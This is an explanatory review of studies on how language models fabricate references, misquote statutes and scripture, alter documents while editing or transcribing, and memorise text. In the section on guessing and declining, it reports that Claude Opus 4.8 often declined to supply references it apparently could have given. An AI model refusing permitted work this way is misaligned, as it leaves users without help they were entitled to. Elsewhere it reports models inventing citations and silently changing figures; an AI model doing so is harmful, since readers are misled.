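The false Schramowski entry that İlter found has an altered title, the wrong journal and a false DOI. Zhao, Tang and Qian did not count how often each error occurs. All four errors leave the reference correctly formatted, so a program that checks only the format will accept it.

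Unlike the other three, title drift can start from a single source. The model rewords the title, which would be fine in a summary of the paper.

### Recent papers are harder

Zhao, Tang and Qian also tested how instructions affect the references that models give. The models answered 144 questions from six subject areas, first with no conditions and then with a limit on publication years. The permitted periods all ended in 2025 and were typically five years long. With the limit, the share of references that closely matched a real record fell from 38.1% to 11.9% for Claude Sonnet and from 23.5% to 1.9% for GPT-4o.

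Under this limit, at most 2.6% of any model's references were dated outside the permitted period. The limit was easy to obey because a model can give an invented paper any year.

*GhostCite* finds that false references become more common with later publication years. The year on a fabricated reference is also made up, so part of the rise could come from models putting recent dates on the references they fabricate. Limiting the years in the prompt avoids this problem, because the researchers then choose the period.

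Naser varied the wording of the request instead. When he asked for "recent and influential" references, 74.1% were false, compared with 55.0% when he asked for "seminal and foundational" ones. All ten models did worse with recent work. Both rates are above the 42% for his whole audit, probably because they come from only some of its prompts. The direction of the difference is therefore more reliable than the exact rates.

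The share of false references also varies by subject. In *GhostCite*, the average ranged from 28.8% in computational linguistics to 80.2% in digital libraries. DeepSeek, the best model overall, had a false share of 2.6% in computer vision and 52.5% in a miscellaneous category. Grok 4 Fast got every reference in artificial intelligence wrong, mostly by joining pieces of the example papers in the prompt, so a model can also blend sources it has been given.

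### Real references tend to come back

Models repeat real references more consistently than fabricated ones. *GhostCite* gave models the same request repeatedly and scored how stable their references were. DeepSeek had the highest average score for valid references, 0.58, while no model averaged above 0.23 for fabricated ones.

Repetition can help identify real papers. Naser found that 88.9% of the references a model gave at least twice for the same prompt were real, as were 95.6% of those given by at least three models. But filtering by repetition discards real papers that only one model recalled, and it cannot show that a repeated paper is relevant.

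Asking a model to judge whether a reference is valid works much less well. *GhostCite* gave its 13 models 50 valid and 50 invalid references from published papers, with web search turned on. The models averaged 38% correct, below the 50% expected from random guessing. Only ERNIE scored above 50%, and it did so by rejecting nearly everything, including 44 of the 50 valid references. It is odd for so many models to do worse than chance on a yes-or-no question, so the test may have been partly at fault.

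### Guessing and declining

Most models guess when they can't recall a reference. In the test by Topaz and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.8 declined in 52.1% of its responses and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 14.9%, and both explained that they could not supply reliable details. The other 24 models declined less than 3% of the time, and most never did.

Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest fabrication rate because it declined to supply some references. Of the references it did supply, 21.3% were fabricated, compared with 13.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which hardly ever declined.

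The two models can be compared using the scoring rule from Kalai and colleagues, with one point for each real paper and three points deducted for each fabrication. In 100 responses, Claude Opus 4.8 would supply about 38 real papers and 10 fabrications and score about 7. Claude Sonnet 4.5 would supply at least 84 real papers and 13 fabrications and score at least 45. Claude Opus 4.8 would score higher only if the deduction for each fabrication were roughly 17 points or more.

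This comparison favors Claude Sonnet 4.5, which gets the point even when most of the author names are wrong or the paper is unrelated to the passage. When the original reference was fabricated, declining may have been the best answer. Still, judging from the figures, Claude Opus 4.8 seems to have often declined when it could have named a real paper.

### Quotations from memory

Models recite famous passages well, but they more often misquote obscure texts, small sections of long texts, and texts that exist in several versions.

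Statutes are convenient for testing exact recall because each provision has an official wording. Zubaer, Wendlinger and colleagues (2026), in *GPBam*, gave 32 models the names and numbers of 200 provisions of German law and asked for the exact text. They scored the answers with ROUGE-L, which measures similarity based on the longest series of words that two texts share in the same order. A high score therefore does not guarantee an exact quotation.

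The models that recited the law most accurately also tended to write the best legal essays (rank correlation 0.92). Giving models the text of the relevant provisions raised their essay scores by only 2 to 6 points out of 100, so accurate recitation is probably a sign of broader legal knowledge rather than the cause of better essays.

In *CLaw*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested ten models, all from early 2025 or before, on all 306 Chinese national statutes, including earlier versions. The best model, Doubao-1.5-Pro, named the right article 58.8% of the time when given the text of a provision. On average, the models got both the article and the paragraph right only about a third as often as they got the article right. They were also better at reciting undivided articles than articles with paragraphs and subparagraphs.

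When DeepSeek-R1 recited a provision wrongly, it sometimes mixed in text from other articles or made a small change that altered the legal meaning. It also sometimes gave the wording of a different, often outdated, version of the law, much as scribes did when copying Jerome's revised Gospels.

Models have similar trouble with exact legal facts. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models, and seven of the ten hardest free-text questions asked only for the judge who wrote a ruling or the number of an article. The four questions about articles all concern a law from 2022, so the models may have failed some of them because the law is recent, but that can't explain why they rarely knew who wrote a ruling from 2003.

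In *IslamicLegalBench* (2026), models fabricated 50% to 70% of the time on two tasks that require precise knowledge of conditions and distinctions in Islamic law. They fabricated very little when applying general legal maxims, although that task was supposed to be harder. The results show that a model can reason fluently about a text it does not know exactly, although the tasks mostly test the content of the law rather than its wording.

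Models also misquote scripture. *Detecting Hallucinations and Recovering Verified Answers in Arabic Islamic Question Answering* (2026) reports an earlier finding that some models, particularly open-source ones, invented Qur'anic verses to justify their answers. *AI and Authenticity in Islamic Research* (2026) found outright invention much less common than vague attribution, in which models wrote "The Prophet said" without giving the collection or number of the saying. A reader cannot easily check such a quotation, and a count of proven fabrications will not include it.

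The literary passages that models reproduce best are often ones that other writers quote. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) measured how likely models were to reproduce passages from books that came out after the models did. The models had practically no chance of reproducing the books' own sentences, which could not have been in their training data. But they had memorised quotations in those books, including a verse from the King James Bible and lines from speeches by Malcolm X and Barack Obama.

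A model given an exact quotation may still name the wrong source. *OWL* (2025) tested whether models could identify a novel's title and author from a passage. A common error was naming a famous but unrelated book. For example, an OLMo 2 model with 13 billion parameters attributed a passage from *Dune* to Richard K. Morgan's *Altered Carbon*.

### How repetition in training affects recall

Famous passages differ from obscure ones in many ways, so isolating the effect of repetition requires a controlled experiment. In *HUBBLE*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) trained models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on web text. They inserted book passages, invented biographies and other texts into the training data, with up to 256 copies of each.

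More copies led to better recall, but the same number of copies led to weaker recall in a model trained on 500 billion tokens than in one trained on 100 billion. If only the proportion mattered, 16 copies in 100 billion tokens would be equivalent to 2,400 in the 15 trillion used to train Llama 3. The real number is probably lower, because larger models memorise from fewer copies. If all the copies came in the first quarter of training, the finished model had forgotten them.

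A language model needs more repetition to reproduce a text exactly than to become familiar with it. After four copies of a Wikipedia passage, the 8-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens predicted the passage measurably better than unseen text. It became measurably more likely to reproduce the passage word for word only after 16 copies. Between those points, a model has learned a text well enough to write something similar but not to quote it. This may explain many of the slightly wrong titles and quotations that models produce.

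When the number of copies was the same, the models recalled passages from popular Project Gutenberg books hardly better than passages from unpopular ones. This suggests that models recall famous passages because the exact words appear so often, and that discussion of the book elsewhere adds little.

The biographies are closer to references, since each lists separate details such as a birthplace, a university, an email address and a long ID string. With 16 copies of a biography in its training data, the same 8-billion-parameter model could almost always supply a missing detail when the prompt contained most of the biography, but it did much worse when given only the person's name. It also remembered some details of a biography better than others. A request for papers on a topic gives a model even less information than a person's name, so a model could have memorised a reference and still fail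 to produce it.

In *FICTIONALQA*, Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues (2025) compared exact recall with knowledge of facts. They had GPT-4o invent events and describe each one in a structured fact sheet and in several kinds of document, including news articles and blog posts. They then trained small Llama and Gemma models on either the fact sheets or the documents, and tested them with multiple-choice questions. The models memorised the fact sheets fastest, but training on them helped least with the questions.

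The comparison is not perfectly fair, because there were far fewer fact sheets than documents and each sheet therefore appeared more often in training. Training on the documents also raised scores on events that the researchers had left out of training, so some of the improvement came from learning the general style of the material.

Wei and colleagues also found that an 8-billion-parameter model got better at supplying details from the name alone when they trained it on many paraphrases of a biography instead of many exact copies. Like a fact sheet, a bibliographic record is compact and usually appears in much the same form. A model trained on many copies of the record may complete it from the title but fail to produce it when someone asks who first made the discovery.

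## Experiments on copying text that the model can see

Few experiments separate the causes of copying errors. A model copying from its prompt can lose its place, or write a likely word where the source has an unlikely one. The software that runs the model can also cause errors by cutting the output short or limiting which tokens the model may choose.

### Long lists of decimals

In the January 2026 test by Haque and colleagues, 11 open models had to copy lists of 100, 300 or 500 decimal numbers, such as 56745205.12641613782888039275, into Python code. Half of the prompts asked only for a variable for each number, and the other half also asked for the sum. Each model tried each list length about 200 times.

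The models copied every number in 41% of the runs with 100 numbers and in none of the 4,400 runs with 300 or 500. For six of the models, the last two columns below give the most numbers copied in any run:

| Model | Perfect runs, 100 numbers | Best run, 300 numbers | Best run, 500 numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 100% | 269 | 271 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 99% | 265 | 259 |
| DeepSeek-R1 70B | 94.5% | 121 | 94 |
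| Llama 3.3 70B | 66.5% | 144 | 135 |
| Mistral Large | 0% | 62 | 61 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 0% | 61 | 61 |

In imperfect runs with 100 numbers, Llama 3.3 omitted about one number per run, while DeepSeek-R1 omitted nearly half the list. A programmer would probably notice that half the numbers were missing, but could easily overlook a single missing number.

An output limit probably explains part of the collapse on the longer lists. Mistral Large never copied more than 62 numbers from either list, and gpt-oss-120b never more than 271. If the models had made scattered errors, their best runs should have contained more numbers when the list was longer. A cap of about 62 numbers would also explain why Mistral Large never finished a list of 100. Haque and colleagues suspect something cut the outputs short, but they could not confirm it because they did not analyse the raw text.

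A cap on output cannot explain the runs that contained none of the numbers, since a copy that stops early still has the start of the list. Such runs made up 45.2% of all runs with 300 numbers and 56.5% with 500. Haque and colleagues think the models lost track of what they had already written. But some models produced such runs less often on the longest list. For gpt-oss-20b, the share fell from 25% at 300 numbers to 6.5% at 500, and for Qwen3-Coder it fell from 95.5% to 52%.

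An input limit may have contributed. Some programs for running models locally shorten prompts over a set length, so a model may have received the numbers without the instructions, or only some of the numbers. Haque and colleagues do not report the limits they used.

The lists of 100 are therefore better evidence about copying. Four models copied them perfectly in more than 94% of runs, including a Llama 3.2 model with only 3 billion parameters. However, the check only searched the code for each number, so a program with the numbers in the wrong order, or with an extra invented number, would count as perfect.

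### Documents edited and changed back

In most office work, a model has to change part of a document and keep the rest. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) tested 19 models on this. It used DELEGATE-52, a collection of real documents and editing tasks from 52 fields, including accounting, crystallography and music notation.

Every task comes with a second instruction that reverses it. For example, a model splits a non-profit's ledger into one file per category of expense. A fresh session of the same model then merges the files back into one ledger in date order. A perfect model would return the original, so the researchers can measure the damage without preparing a correct answer for each task. If s is the original document and ŝ is the version that comes back after k instructions, the score is

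RS@k = sim(s, ŝ)

where sim is a similarity function written for that type of document. For a recipe, a program extracts the ingredients, steps and tips and compares them with the original. Writing 200 g of butter as 0.2 kg costs nothing, but writing 800 g costs a lot. The score therefore measures how much of the content survived, and a document can score well without matching the original exactly.

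Each test chained ten round trips, or 20 instructions. The documents were a few thousand tokens long, and the prompt also contained irrelevant files. Scores are out of 100:

| Model | After 2 instructions | After 10 | After 20 | After 20, if every round trip did as much damage as the first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 86.6 | 80.9 | 72.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2 | 79.5 | 73.1 | 55.0 |
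| GPT-5.4 | 94.3 | 79.4 | 71.5 | 55.6 |
| GPT-4o | 45.6 | 18.8 | 14.7 | under 0.1 |

The top three models lost an average of 25% of the content. They lost less than the first round trip would predict, partly because each document had only five to ten tasks, so later round trips repeated earlier ones. In a smaller test, GPT-5.4 scored 87.1 after repeating a single task ten times and 66.9 after working through different tasks.

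For every model, more than 80% of the total loss came from sudden drops of at least 10 points in a single round trip. Gemini 3.1 Pro had at least one such drop in 38% of its runs, and GPT-5.4 in 55%. The average loss of 25% therefore combines many documents that came back fairly intact with others that were badly damaged.

The models preserved Python code best. Laban and colleagues call a model ready for a field if it still scores at least 98 after 20 instructions. Seventeen of the 19 models passed in Python, the only field where most did. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed in only 11 of the 52 fields.

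In single round trips with GPT-5.2, repetitive and highly structured documents also fared better than prose. Wen and colleagues found the opposite for repetitive strings. The results may differ because a table's values vary even though its layout repeats, which makes it easier for a model to track its position.

Stronger models also damage documents differently. Laban and colleagues counted how many items, such as ledger entries, the models returned. They classed missing items as deletion and the rest of the lost score as corruption. If a model returns nine of ten ingredients and the recipe scores 0.7, deletion accounts for 0.1 of the loss and corruption for 0.2. Deletion made up 70% to 73% of the damage for GPT-4o and GPT-5 Nano, but only 22% to 27% for Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

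Corruption now accounts for more of the damage than deletion, mainly because deletion has fallen. If these shares apply to the final scores, GPT-4o lost about 61 points to deletion and 24 to corruption, while Claude Opus 4.6 lost about 7 to deletion and 20 to corruption. The remaining damage is harder to notice because altering a figure, unlike deleting text, does not make a document shorter.

The counting method may exaggerate the shift, because it counts an item as corrupted when the model drops it and invents a replacement. When the researchers labelled individual failures instead, the share of deletions ranged only from 28% for Claude Opus 4.6 to 43% for GPT-4o.

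Round trips are an imperfect test of copying. A ledger entry may end up in the wrong place because the model misclassified it, and the score does not show which half of the round trip went wrong. The models also carried out only part of the instruction in about one step in six, and since a partial edit is easier to reverse, the scores may be slightly too high.

The main experiment also required the models to write out the whole document every time, whereas a program that changes only the necessary lines would leave the others untouched. When Laban and colleagues gave models tools for reading files, writing files and running code, GPT-5.4's final score fell slightly, from 71.5 to 68.3. But the tools were basic, and GPT-5.4 still wrote out the files itself about half the time, so better editing tools could give a different result.

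The 25% figure also describes models available in March 2026. OpenAI's scores rose from 14.7 to 71.5 in the 16 months between the tested versions of GPT-4o and GPT-5.4, so newer models probably lose less. Losses are larger on longer documents. GPT-5.4 ended with a score of 91.4 on documents of 1,000 tokens and 59.9 on documents of 10,000.

### Unlikely words

McCoy and colleagues found that GPT-4 also had trouble with unlikely sentences in a simpler task than the cipher one, where it only had to reverse the order of the words it was given. It was right 97% of the time when the correct answer was a likely sentence and 53% of the time when it was an unlikely one.

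In another of their tasks, GPT-4 had to swap every "a", "an" or "the" with the word before it and leave everything else alone. Given a nonsense sentence that began "It few with it to lying", it wrote "It flew with a few kinds", changing words that it only needed to copy.

OpenAI's o1, which reasons at length before it answers, did much better than GPT-4 but was still less accurate when the answer was unlikely. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) reports that a preview version given the cipher task decoded 92% of the most likely sentences and 47% of the least likely. The 45-point gap is slightly wider than GPT-4's 38 points (51% against 13%), so o1 was more accurate but no less sensitive to probability. It also tended to use more reasoning tokens when the answer was unlikely.

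Training for reasoning helped more with unusual tasks. Earlier models were much better at forming acronyms from the first letters of words than from the second letters, while o1 did both almost perfectly. McCoy and colleagues suggest that the preference for likely text could arise while o1 writes its reasoning or when it chooses between possible answers. As one remedy, they propose giving such tasks to a component that does not use probabilities, such as a Python program.

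### Transcription that corrects the source

GPT-4 and o1 are old models, but newer ones show a similar tendency. Vision-language models, which accept images as well as text, sometimes correct the spelling of a scanned page when they transcribe it. In *Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?* (2026), Lee, Ak and colleagues at Amazon tested 15 systems on 1,455 one-page documents in English, Chinese and Korean. They scrambled the letters of some words and replaced letters in others with random or similar-looking ones, changing about 5% of the characters. The altered words were clearly printed, so a faithful transcription would include the misspellings.

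The systems included two traditional programs for optical character recognition (OCR), which identify characters without a language model. One of these was Tesseract. Some results for scrambled English words:

| System | Scrambled words transcribed wrongly | Share of those errors that restored the original word | Scrambled words restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tesseract | 0.69% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.60% | 0% | 0% |
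| GPT-5.4 mini | 3.37% | 24.0% | 0.8% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 3.00% | 27.4% | 0.8% |
| olmOCR-2-7B | 4.81% | 58.6% | 2.8% |
| InternVL3.5-4B | 10.40% | 46.4% | 4.8% |

The figures in the third column are shares of the errors, though Lee and colleagues sometimes describe them as shares of all altered words. The last column is the product of the two before it. Even the worst system restored fewer than one scrambled word in twenty, and Gemini 3 Flash restored none, so a system with a language model does not inevitably correct scrambled words.

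The altered words also led to errors elsewhere on the page. Qwen3-VL-4B got 0.40% of words wrong on clean pages, but 2.93% of the unaltered words wrong on pages that contained scrambled words. A typical page would have about 2 errors in the scrambled words and 16 in the rest, so someone who checked only the odd-looking words would miss most of the mistakes. Tesseract's error rate on unaltered words rose only from 0.40% to 0.57%.

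Lee and colleagues also highlighted single words and asked Qwen3-VL-4B to read them. The model restored the original spelling of 7.6% to 10% of scrambled words with four to six letters, and of none with eight or more. These percentages are based on only about 20 restored words. The model never restored a word whose letters had been replaced at random, presumably because nothing was left to suggest the original. A model may therefore be more likely to correct a name or old spelling that resembles a common word than to correct a random key.

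Telling Qwen3-VL-4B not to correct anything lowered its error rate on pages with scrambled words from 2.33% to 1.73%, but raised it on clean pages from 0.29% to 0.66%. Larger models in the same family read clean pages better but did not consistently copy altered ones more faithfully.

Lee and colleagues knew the correct text because they had made the pages themselves. With an existing document, researchers first have to establish it. The DAISY Consortium's *Can a Vision LLM Faithfully Transcribe Two Million Words?* compares conversions of a 317-page Canadian inquiry report with the text stored in its PDF. Google's Gemini Flash 3.5 initially appeared to get 3.34% of the words wrong, but the stored text itself had errors, such as "COvID-19" and hyphens kept from the ends of lines. İlter's first audit had gone wrong in a similar way.

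After checking the printed pages, the DAISY Consortium attributed only four changes in about 70,000 words to Gemini. The model had corrected "theme" to "them" and "came" to "come", respelled a Mi'kmaq name, and misread the surname "Mae" as "Mac". The consortium lists about 660 faults in the PDF, while 3.34% of 70,000 words is about 2,300. It may have counted recurring faults only once, but the published figures do not fully account for the difference.

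Four changes in 70,000 words is a tiny error rate, but most of those words contained nothing to correct. It is more informative to measure what share of the mistakes in the source were corrected. Marker, another conversion program, corrected the same four typing or grammar mistakes in every run, and Gemini corrected two of them. Four mistakes are too few to give a reliable rate, but they show how a model can copy nearly every word exactly and still correct many of the errors it encounters.

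Instructing Gemini to transcribe the report character for character reduced its changes to between zero and two in each of five runs. The remaining changes varied from run to run, so comparing several transcriptions would reveal some of them. It would not reveal errors that recur in every run. Mistral OCR changed the place name Portapique to "Portuguese" in all five runs, and Marker changed "denturist" to "dentist" every time.

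ABBYY FineReader, a traditional OCR program, kept the report's typing mistakes. It dropped some accents until the consortium added French to its settings, after which one error remained. But traditional programs are not always safer. In the Amazon study, Tesseract got 40% of Korean words wrong on clean pages.

Handwriting is harder for models to transcribe. In *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Handwritten Text Recognition*, Crosilla, Klic and Colavizza (2025) told eight models from late 2024 to transcribe pages without correcting the spelling. GPT-4o mini got 1.7% of characters wrong in modern English handwriting. The best model on 18th-century Italian manuscripts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, got 20.6% wrong. These error rates include both misread letters and corrected spellings, so they can't be used to tell how often the models followed the instruction.

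Crosilla and colleagues then asked the models to check their transcriptions against the images, but this did not consistently improve accuracy. On modern English, GPT-4o's error rate fell from 1.75% to 1.39%, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rose from 1.75% to 8.55%. The wording of the request may partly explain this, because the researchers told the models to correct "any spelling errors" after telling them in the original prompt to leave the spelling alone.

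### Alterations caused by decoding settings

The way the software chooses tokens can also alter copied text. Elguendouze, Hain and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting Arguments, Not Just Classifying Them*, had three older models reproduce texts while adding tags around claims and the premises that support them. Everything except the tags was supposed to stay the same. On a collection of persuasive essays, the models preserved these shares of the text:

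| Model | With one example in the prompt | After training on the task |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 48.1% | 99.8% |
| OPT 6.7B | 60.3% | 99.1% |
| Llama 3 8B | 55.1% | 92.1% |

After training, Llama 3 was the best at finding arguments and the worst at preserving the text. Few of its alterations were changes of wording. Substituted words made up 0.28% of the text and spelling changes 0.11%. Most of the rest came from outright failures, such as loops and badly formed tags.

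Elguendouze and colleagues traced some of the alterations to their decoding settings. A limit on the number of new tokens sometimes cut the output short, the same problem Haque and colleagues suspected in the decimal test. A rule against repeating sequences of words sometimes sent the model into a loop. Such a rule is unsuitable for copying because a faithful copy must include any repetition in the source.

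They also blame some substituted words on a setting that let the model sample from its entire vocabulary. This explanation is less convincing because their other settings made the model take its most probable token almost every time, so it probably ranked the wrong words highest.

A similar setting may have affected the handwriting test. Crosilla and colleagues often applied a repetition penalty to the open models they ran themselves. This penalty makes a model less likely to reuse tokens it has already written. Ordinary prose constantly reuses words such as "the", so the penalty could have caused transcription errors and made the open models look worse than they were.

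## What happens inside a model when it copies, recalls or paraphrases

A model's output often does not show why the model changed a word it was supposed to copy. Researchers with access to the model's weights can investigate the cause by recording its internal calculations, altering them and seeing how the output changes.

A transformer processes text in layers. For each token it keeps a long list of numbers, the *hidden state*, which every layer updates. Each layer contains several *attention heads*. At each position, a head gives every earlier token a weight and brings in information from the tokens with the largest weights. Llama-2-7b, an open model from Meta with 7 billion parameters, has 1,024 heads. The rest of the layer consists of simple units, or *neurons*, that work on each position separately.

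*Ablation* removes a component's contribution by replacing its output with zero, or with its average over ordinary text. Researchers then check which tasks the model can no longer do. In *patching*, they run the model on two prompts and insert a component's output from the first run into the second. If the second answer shifts towards the first, the component carries information that affects the answer.

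### Two routes for copying

Researchers have known since 2021 about *induction heads*, which copy one token at a time. If the current token occurred earlier in the text, an induction head finds the token that followed it there and makes that token more likely to come next. The transformer in Jelassi and colleagues' proof copies in much the same way. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) counted 13 to 15 induction heads in ordinary models with 1.7 billion parameters, and only 4 in models that had a separate component for copying.

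Some attention heads use more than recent tokens to find where to copy from. In tests on novels, *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (2026) found cases where heads copied correctly from an earlier occurrence of a token even though different tokens preceded the two occurrences.

In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (2025), Feucht, Todd and colleagues identified a second kind of head, which copies the meaning of a whole word. To find these heads, they wrote prompts containing a string of random tokens followed by a word such as "waxwing", which the tokeniser splits into "w", "ax" and "wing". The prompt then repeated the random tokens, so the model could predict "waxwing" next. In a second version of each prompt, the first string was different, which left the model nothing to copy.

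The team patched one head at a time from the first version into the second, at the last random token before "waxwing". If this made "ax" more likely, the head must have carried information about more than the next token, which was "w". They found the token-copying heads in a similar way, but they replaced the word with random tokens and measured the probability of the next token.

The two kinds of head also attended to different tokens. When the next word to copy was "windowpane", token heads in Llama-2-7b attended to its first token, "window", and concept heads attended to its last, "ane". A few heads did some of both.

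Feucht and colleagues then ablated each kind in turn. The model had to continue a numbered list of words by copying, translating or otherwise converting an earlier list. For Llama-2-7b, the results were:

| Task | Without the top token heads | Without the top concept heads |
|---|---|---|
| Copy random tokens | Fails | Unaffected |
| Copy English words | Unaffected | Unaffected |
| Translate, or give synonyms or antonyms | Unaffected | Much worse |

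The model could still copy English words after either ablation because both kinds of head can copy them. Random tokens have no meaning as a group, so only the token heads can copy them. The same should be true of an API key or the arbitrary part of a DOI.

When the team ablated the top 32 token heads, about 3% of the total, Llama-2-7b began to paraphrase sentences that it had previously copied exactly. One test sentence came from Nabokov's novel *Pale Fire*:

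| Original | With 32 token heads ablated |
|---|---|
| "I have reread, not without pleasure, my comments to his lines" | "I have reread my comments on his lines" |
| "have caught myself borrowing" | "have caught myself many times borrowing" |
| "from my poet's fiery orb" | "from his fiery orb" |

The ablated model kept the unusual phrase "opalescent light" but moved it to the end of the sentence. Scribes who remembered the sense of a phrase but not its wording made similar changes. Llama-3-8b, given a short Python loop to copy, rewrote it as more compact code that did the same thing.

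Feucht and colleagues give only a few examples of paraphrases, and they chose 32 heads because that number showed the effect without stopping the copying. The list tasks are stronger evidence because each used 1,024 prompts. Both experiments show that a model without those token heads misquotes in a familiar way, but they don't show that ordinary misquotations happen because token heads fail.

The separation was less clear in other models. In OLMo-2-7b, ablating concept heads also harmed the copying of random tokens. In Pythia-6.9b, ablating token heads harmed translation, synonyms and antonyms, and the researchers write, "We do not have a good explanation for this result." They suggest that the two kinds of head may be partly fused in Pythia, which trained on 0.3 trillion tokens, while the others trained on at least 2 trillion. With 32 token heads ablated, Pythia replaced the end of the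 Nabokov sentence with a remark about agreeing with the comments. With 16 ablated, it got most of the wording right when given more of the opening.

Another experiment tested what the concept heads carry. The team took the heads' output from a prompt for translating the word for "child" from Spanish to Italian, and patched it into a prompt for translating a different word from Japanese to Chinese. Llama-2-7b then tended to write the Chinese word for "child", so the heads had carried over the meaning but not the Italian word. This is useful for translation and explanation, but it means the concept heads alone cannot preserve an author's choice of words.

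### Starting and continuing a memorised passage

In *Understanding Verbatim Memorization in LLMs Through Circuit Discovery*, Lasy, Knees and Woltran (2025) studied recall by looking for the parts of a model that start a memorised passage and the parts that keep it going. They used a very small model, GPT-Neo-125m, and 4,047 Wikipedia passages. Given the first 50 tokens of any of them, the model reproduced the next 50 exactly.

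The researchers shortened each prompt until the model stopped reproducing the passage. At that point a single token often made the difference. For one prompt about a South Korean fencer, the memorised text continued with a full stop, but the model predicted "who". To study how the model starts reproducing a passage, they paired such prompts with similar sentences that it had not memorised but would continue with the same token as the memorised text. To study how it continues a passage, they compared its calculations after the memorised token with those after the token it had predicted.

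For each task they looked for a *circuit*, a small set of connections between components that accounts for at least 85% of the effect. The circuit for starting a memorised passage had 141 connections, or 0.43% of the model, and the circuit for continuing one had 14. Patching the starting circuit also stopped passages that were already under way, cutting the model's accuracy on the memorised token from 97% to about 13%. The continuing circuit had much less influence on whether a passage started.

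Lasy and colleagues suggest that a compact trigger determines when a model uses memorised text, while the text itself is spread through the network. The evidence for this is weak. The sentences paired with the fencer prompt also led to a full stop, so the circuit may simply predict a full stop. Neither circuit worked well when the researchers used zeros or averages instead of activations from their matched prompts. They also found it much easier to stop a memorised passage than to restart one, and acknowledge that their patches may stop passages just by promoting other tokens.

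### Recitation and recollection during training

Most passages that models memorise occur many times in the training data, but some occur only a few times. *Don't Forget!* (Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) compares the two kinds in Pythia models with 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters. It uses *recitation* for memorised passages that occur more than five times and *recollection* for those that occur five times or fewer. The team counted a passage as memorised if the model, given its first 32 tokens, reproduced the next 32 exactly. They studied 32 passages of each kind, along with two control groups of passages that the models had not memorised.

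Training changes the weights slightly after each batch of text. The researchers measured how closely such a change matched the direction that would make a given passage more likely. A score of 1 is a perfect match, 0 means no relation, and a negative score means the change makes the passage less likely. In the 1-billion-parameter model, the change from training on a passage itself scored 0.3 to 0.4 for recited passages, about 0.25 for recollected ones and 0.18 for the controls.

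Training on other text affected the two kinds of passage differently. The scores for recollected passages stayed near zero, while those for recited passages became negative early on and kept falling. Other text was therefore constantly overwriting the recited passages, and the model had to see them repeatedly to retain them. This agrees with Wei and colleagues' finding that models forget passages they see only early in training.

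Not being overwritten cannot fully explain recollection, because the controls also scored near zero and the model did not memorise them. The recollected passages are also unrepresentative, because the researchers chose them from text the models were known to have memorised, which excluded rare passages that were overwritten. Wei and colleagues, who chose their own passages, needed 16 copies. The scores are estimates, since the Pythia developers did not publish everything needed to reconstruct the original updates.

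Much of the memorising happened early. By step 256 of training, the model predicted recited passages better than the controls. It did the same for recollected passages by about step 1,000, less than 1% of the way through training. By step 10,000, the model's top choice was correct for more than 80% of the tokens in memorised passages.

Eichin and colleagues also found that when they ran the models themselves, 10% to 20% of the passages on the published list were not reproduced exactly. Only a small share of tokens differed, which the team attributes to slight numerical differences in hardware and software. A passage can therefore pass an exact-match test on one computer and fail on another.

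### Where memorised text is stored

Setting well under 0.1% of the 1-billion-parameter model's internal weights to zero stopped it from reproducing any of the memorised passages and had little effect on its predictions for the controls. In models up to that size, disabling a single attention head was enough.

In *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories* (2026), Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro conclude instead that memorisation is spread across many heads. They removed 729 of the 1,200 heads in GPT-2-XL, a model from 2019, choosing heads that the model did not need for predicting Wikipedia text. Its predictions there improved slightly, but the number of 32-token continuations it could reproduce exactly fell from 5,540 to 473. When they used a different test to choose the heads, they removed a different set of 558, and the number fell to 1,133.

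Both results can be true. If every memorised passage depends on one head to process the prompt, ablating that head stops recall even if the passages are stored elsewhere. Removing hundreds of heads can also disturb recall even if none of them stores the text. Exact recall is easily disturbed, since an error rate of about 7% per token would account for the whole fall from 5,540 to 473 under the earlier formula for independent errors.

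Removing 729 heads at random reduced the count further, to 330, but ruined the model's general predictions. Choosing the heads carefully therefore did more to protect ordinary language ability than to target memory.

Pruning also lowered the model's confidence, especially in memorised passages. Before pruning, the model typically favoured its first choice over its second by about 2,200 to 1 in those passages and 8 to 1 in other text. After pruning, the odds were about 47 to 1 and 6 to 1. Very high confidence is thus a sign of exact recall, at least in this model, although Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro note that their evidence does not establish what causes it.

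Studies that compare layers suggest that early and late layers have different roles. Eichin and colleagues found that most memorising and forgetting happened in the lower layers. *A Comparative Analysis of LLM Memorization at Statistical and Internal Levels* (2026) proposes that early layers prepare exact recall and later ones turn it into output. In that study, the probability of the next token rose sharply in the late layers for both memorised and unmemorised text, so the rise alone does not indicate recall.

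### Signs of error in each citation field

A reference is harder to study than a memorised passage because some of its fields can be right and others wrong. Chen and colleagues found in their tests that author names were the least accurate field. They also trained *linear probes* on the hidden states of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct to predict whether each field was wrong. A linear probe is a simple classifier that takes a weighted sum of the numbers in a hidden state.

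A probe's AUC is the chance that it gives a higher error score to a randomly chosen wrong field than to a randomly chosen right one, so an AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. Probes had AUCs of 0.81 to 0.92 on the field they were trained for but only 0.46 to 0.59 on other fields, so a probe that could detect false authors was nearly useless for titles or DOIs.

The researchers infer that the model represents errors in each field separately. A simpler explanation may be that names, years and DOIs are such different strings that a probe relies on features of one that the others lack. The separation was also weaker in a second model, Mistral-Small-24B, where probes transferred noticeably better between fields.

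Chen and colleagues ran the probes on references that were already written, so a probe could use the content of the field. The results therefore don't show that the model detected its mistakes as it made them. The probe for wrong years worked best at the second layer tested, near the bottom of the network, where a hidden state still mostly reflects its own token. That probe may have learned that some years are more often wrong than others.

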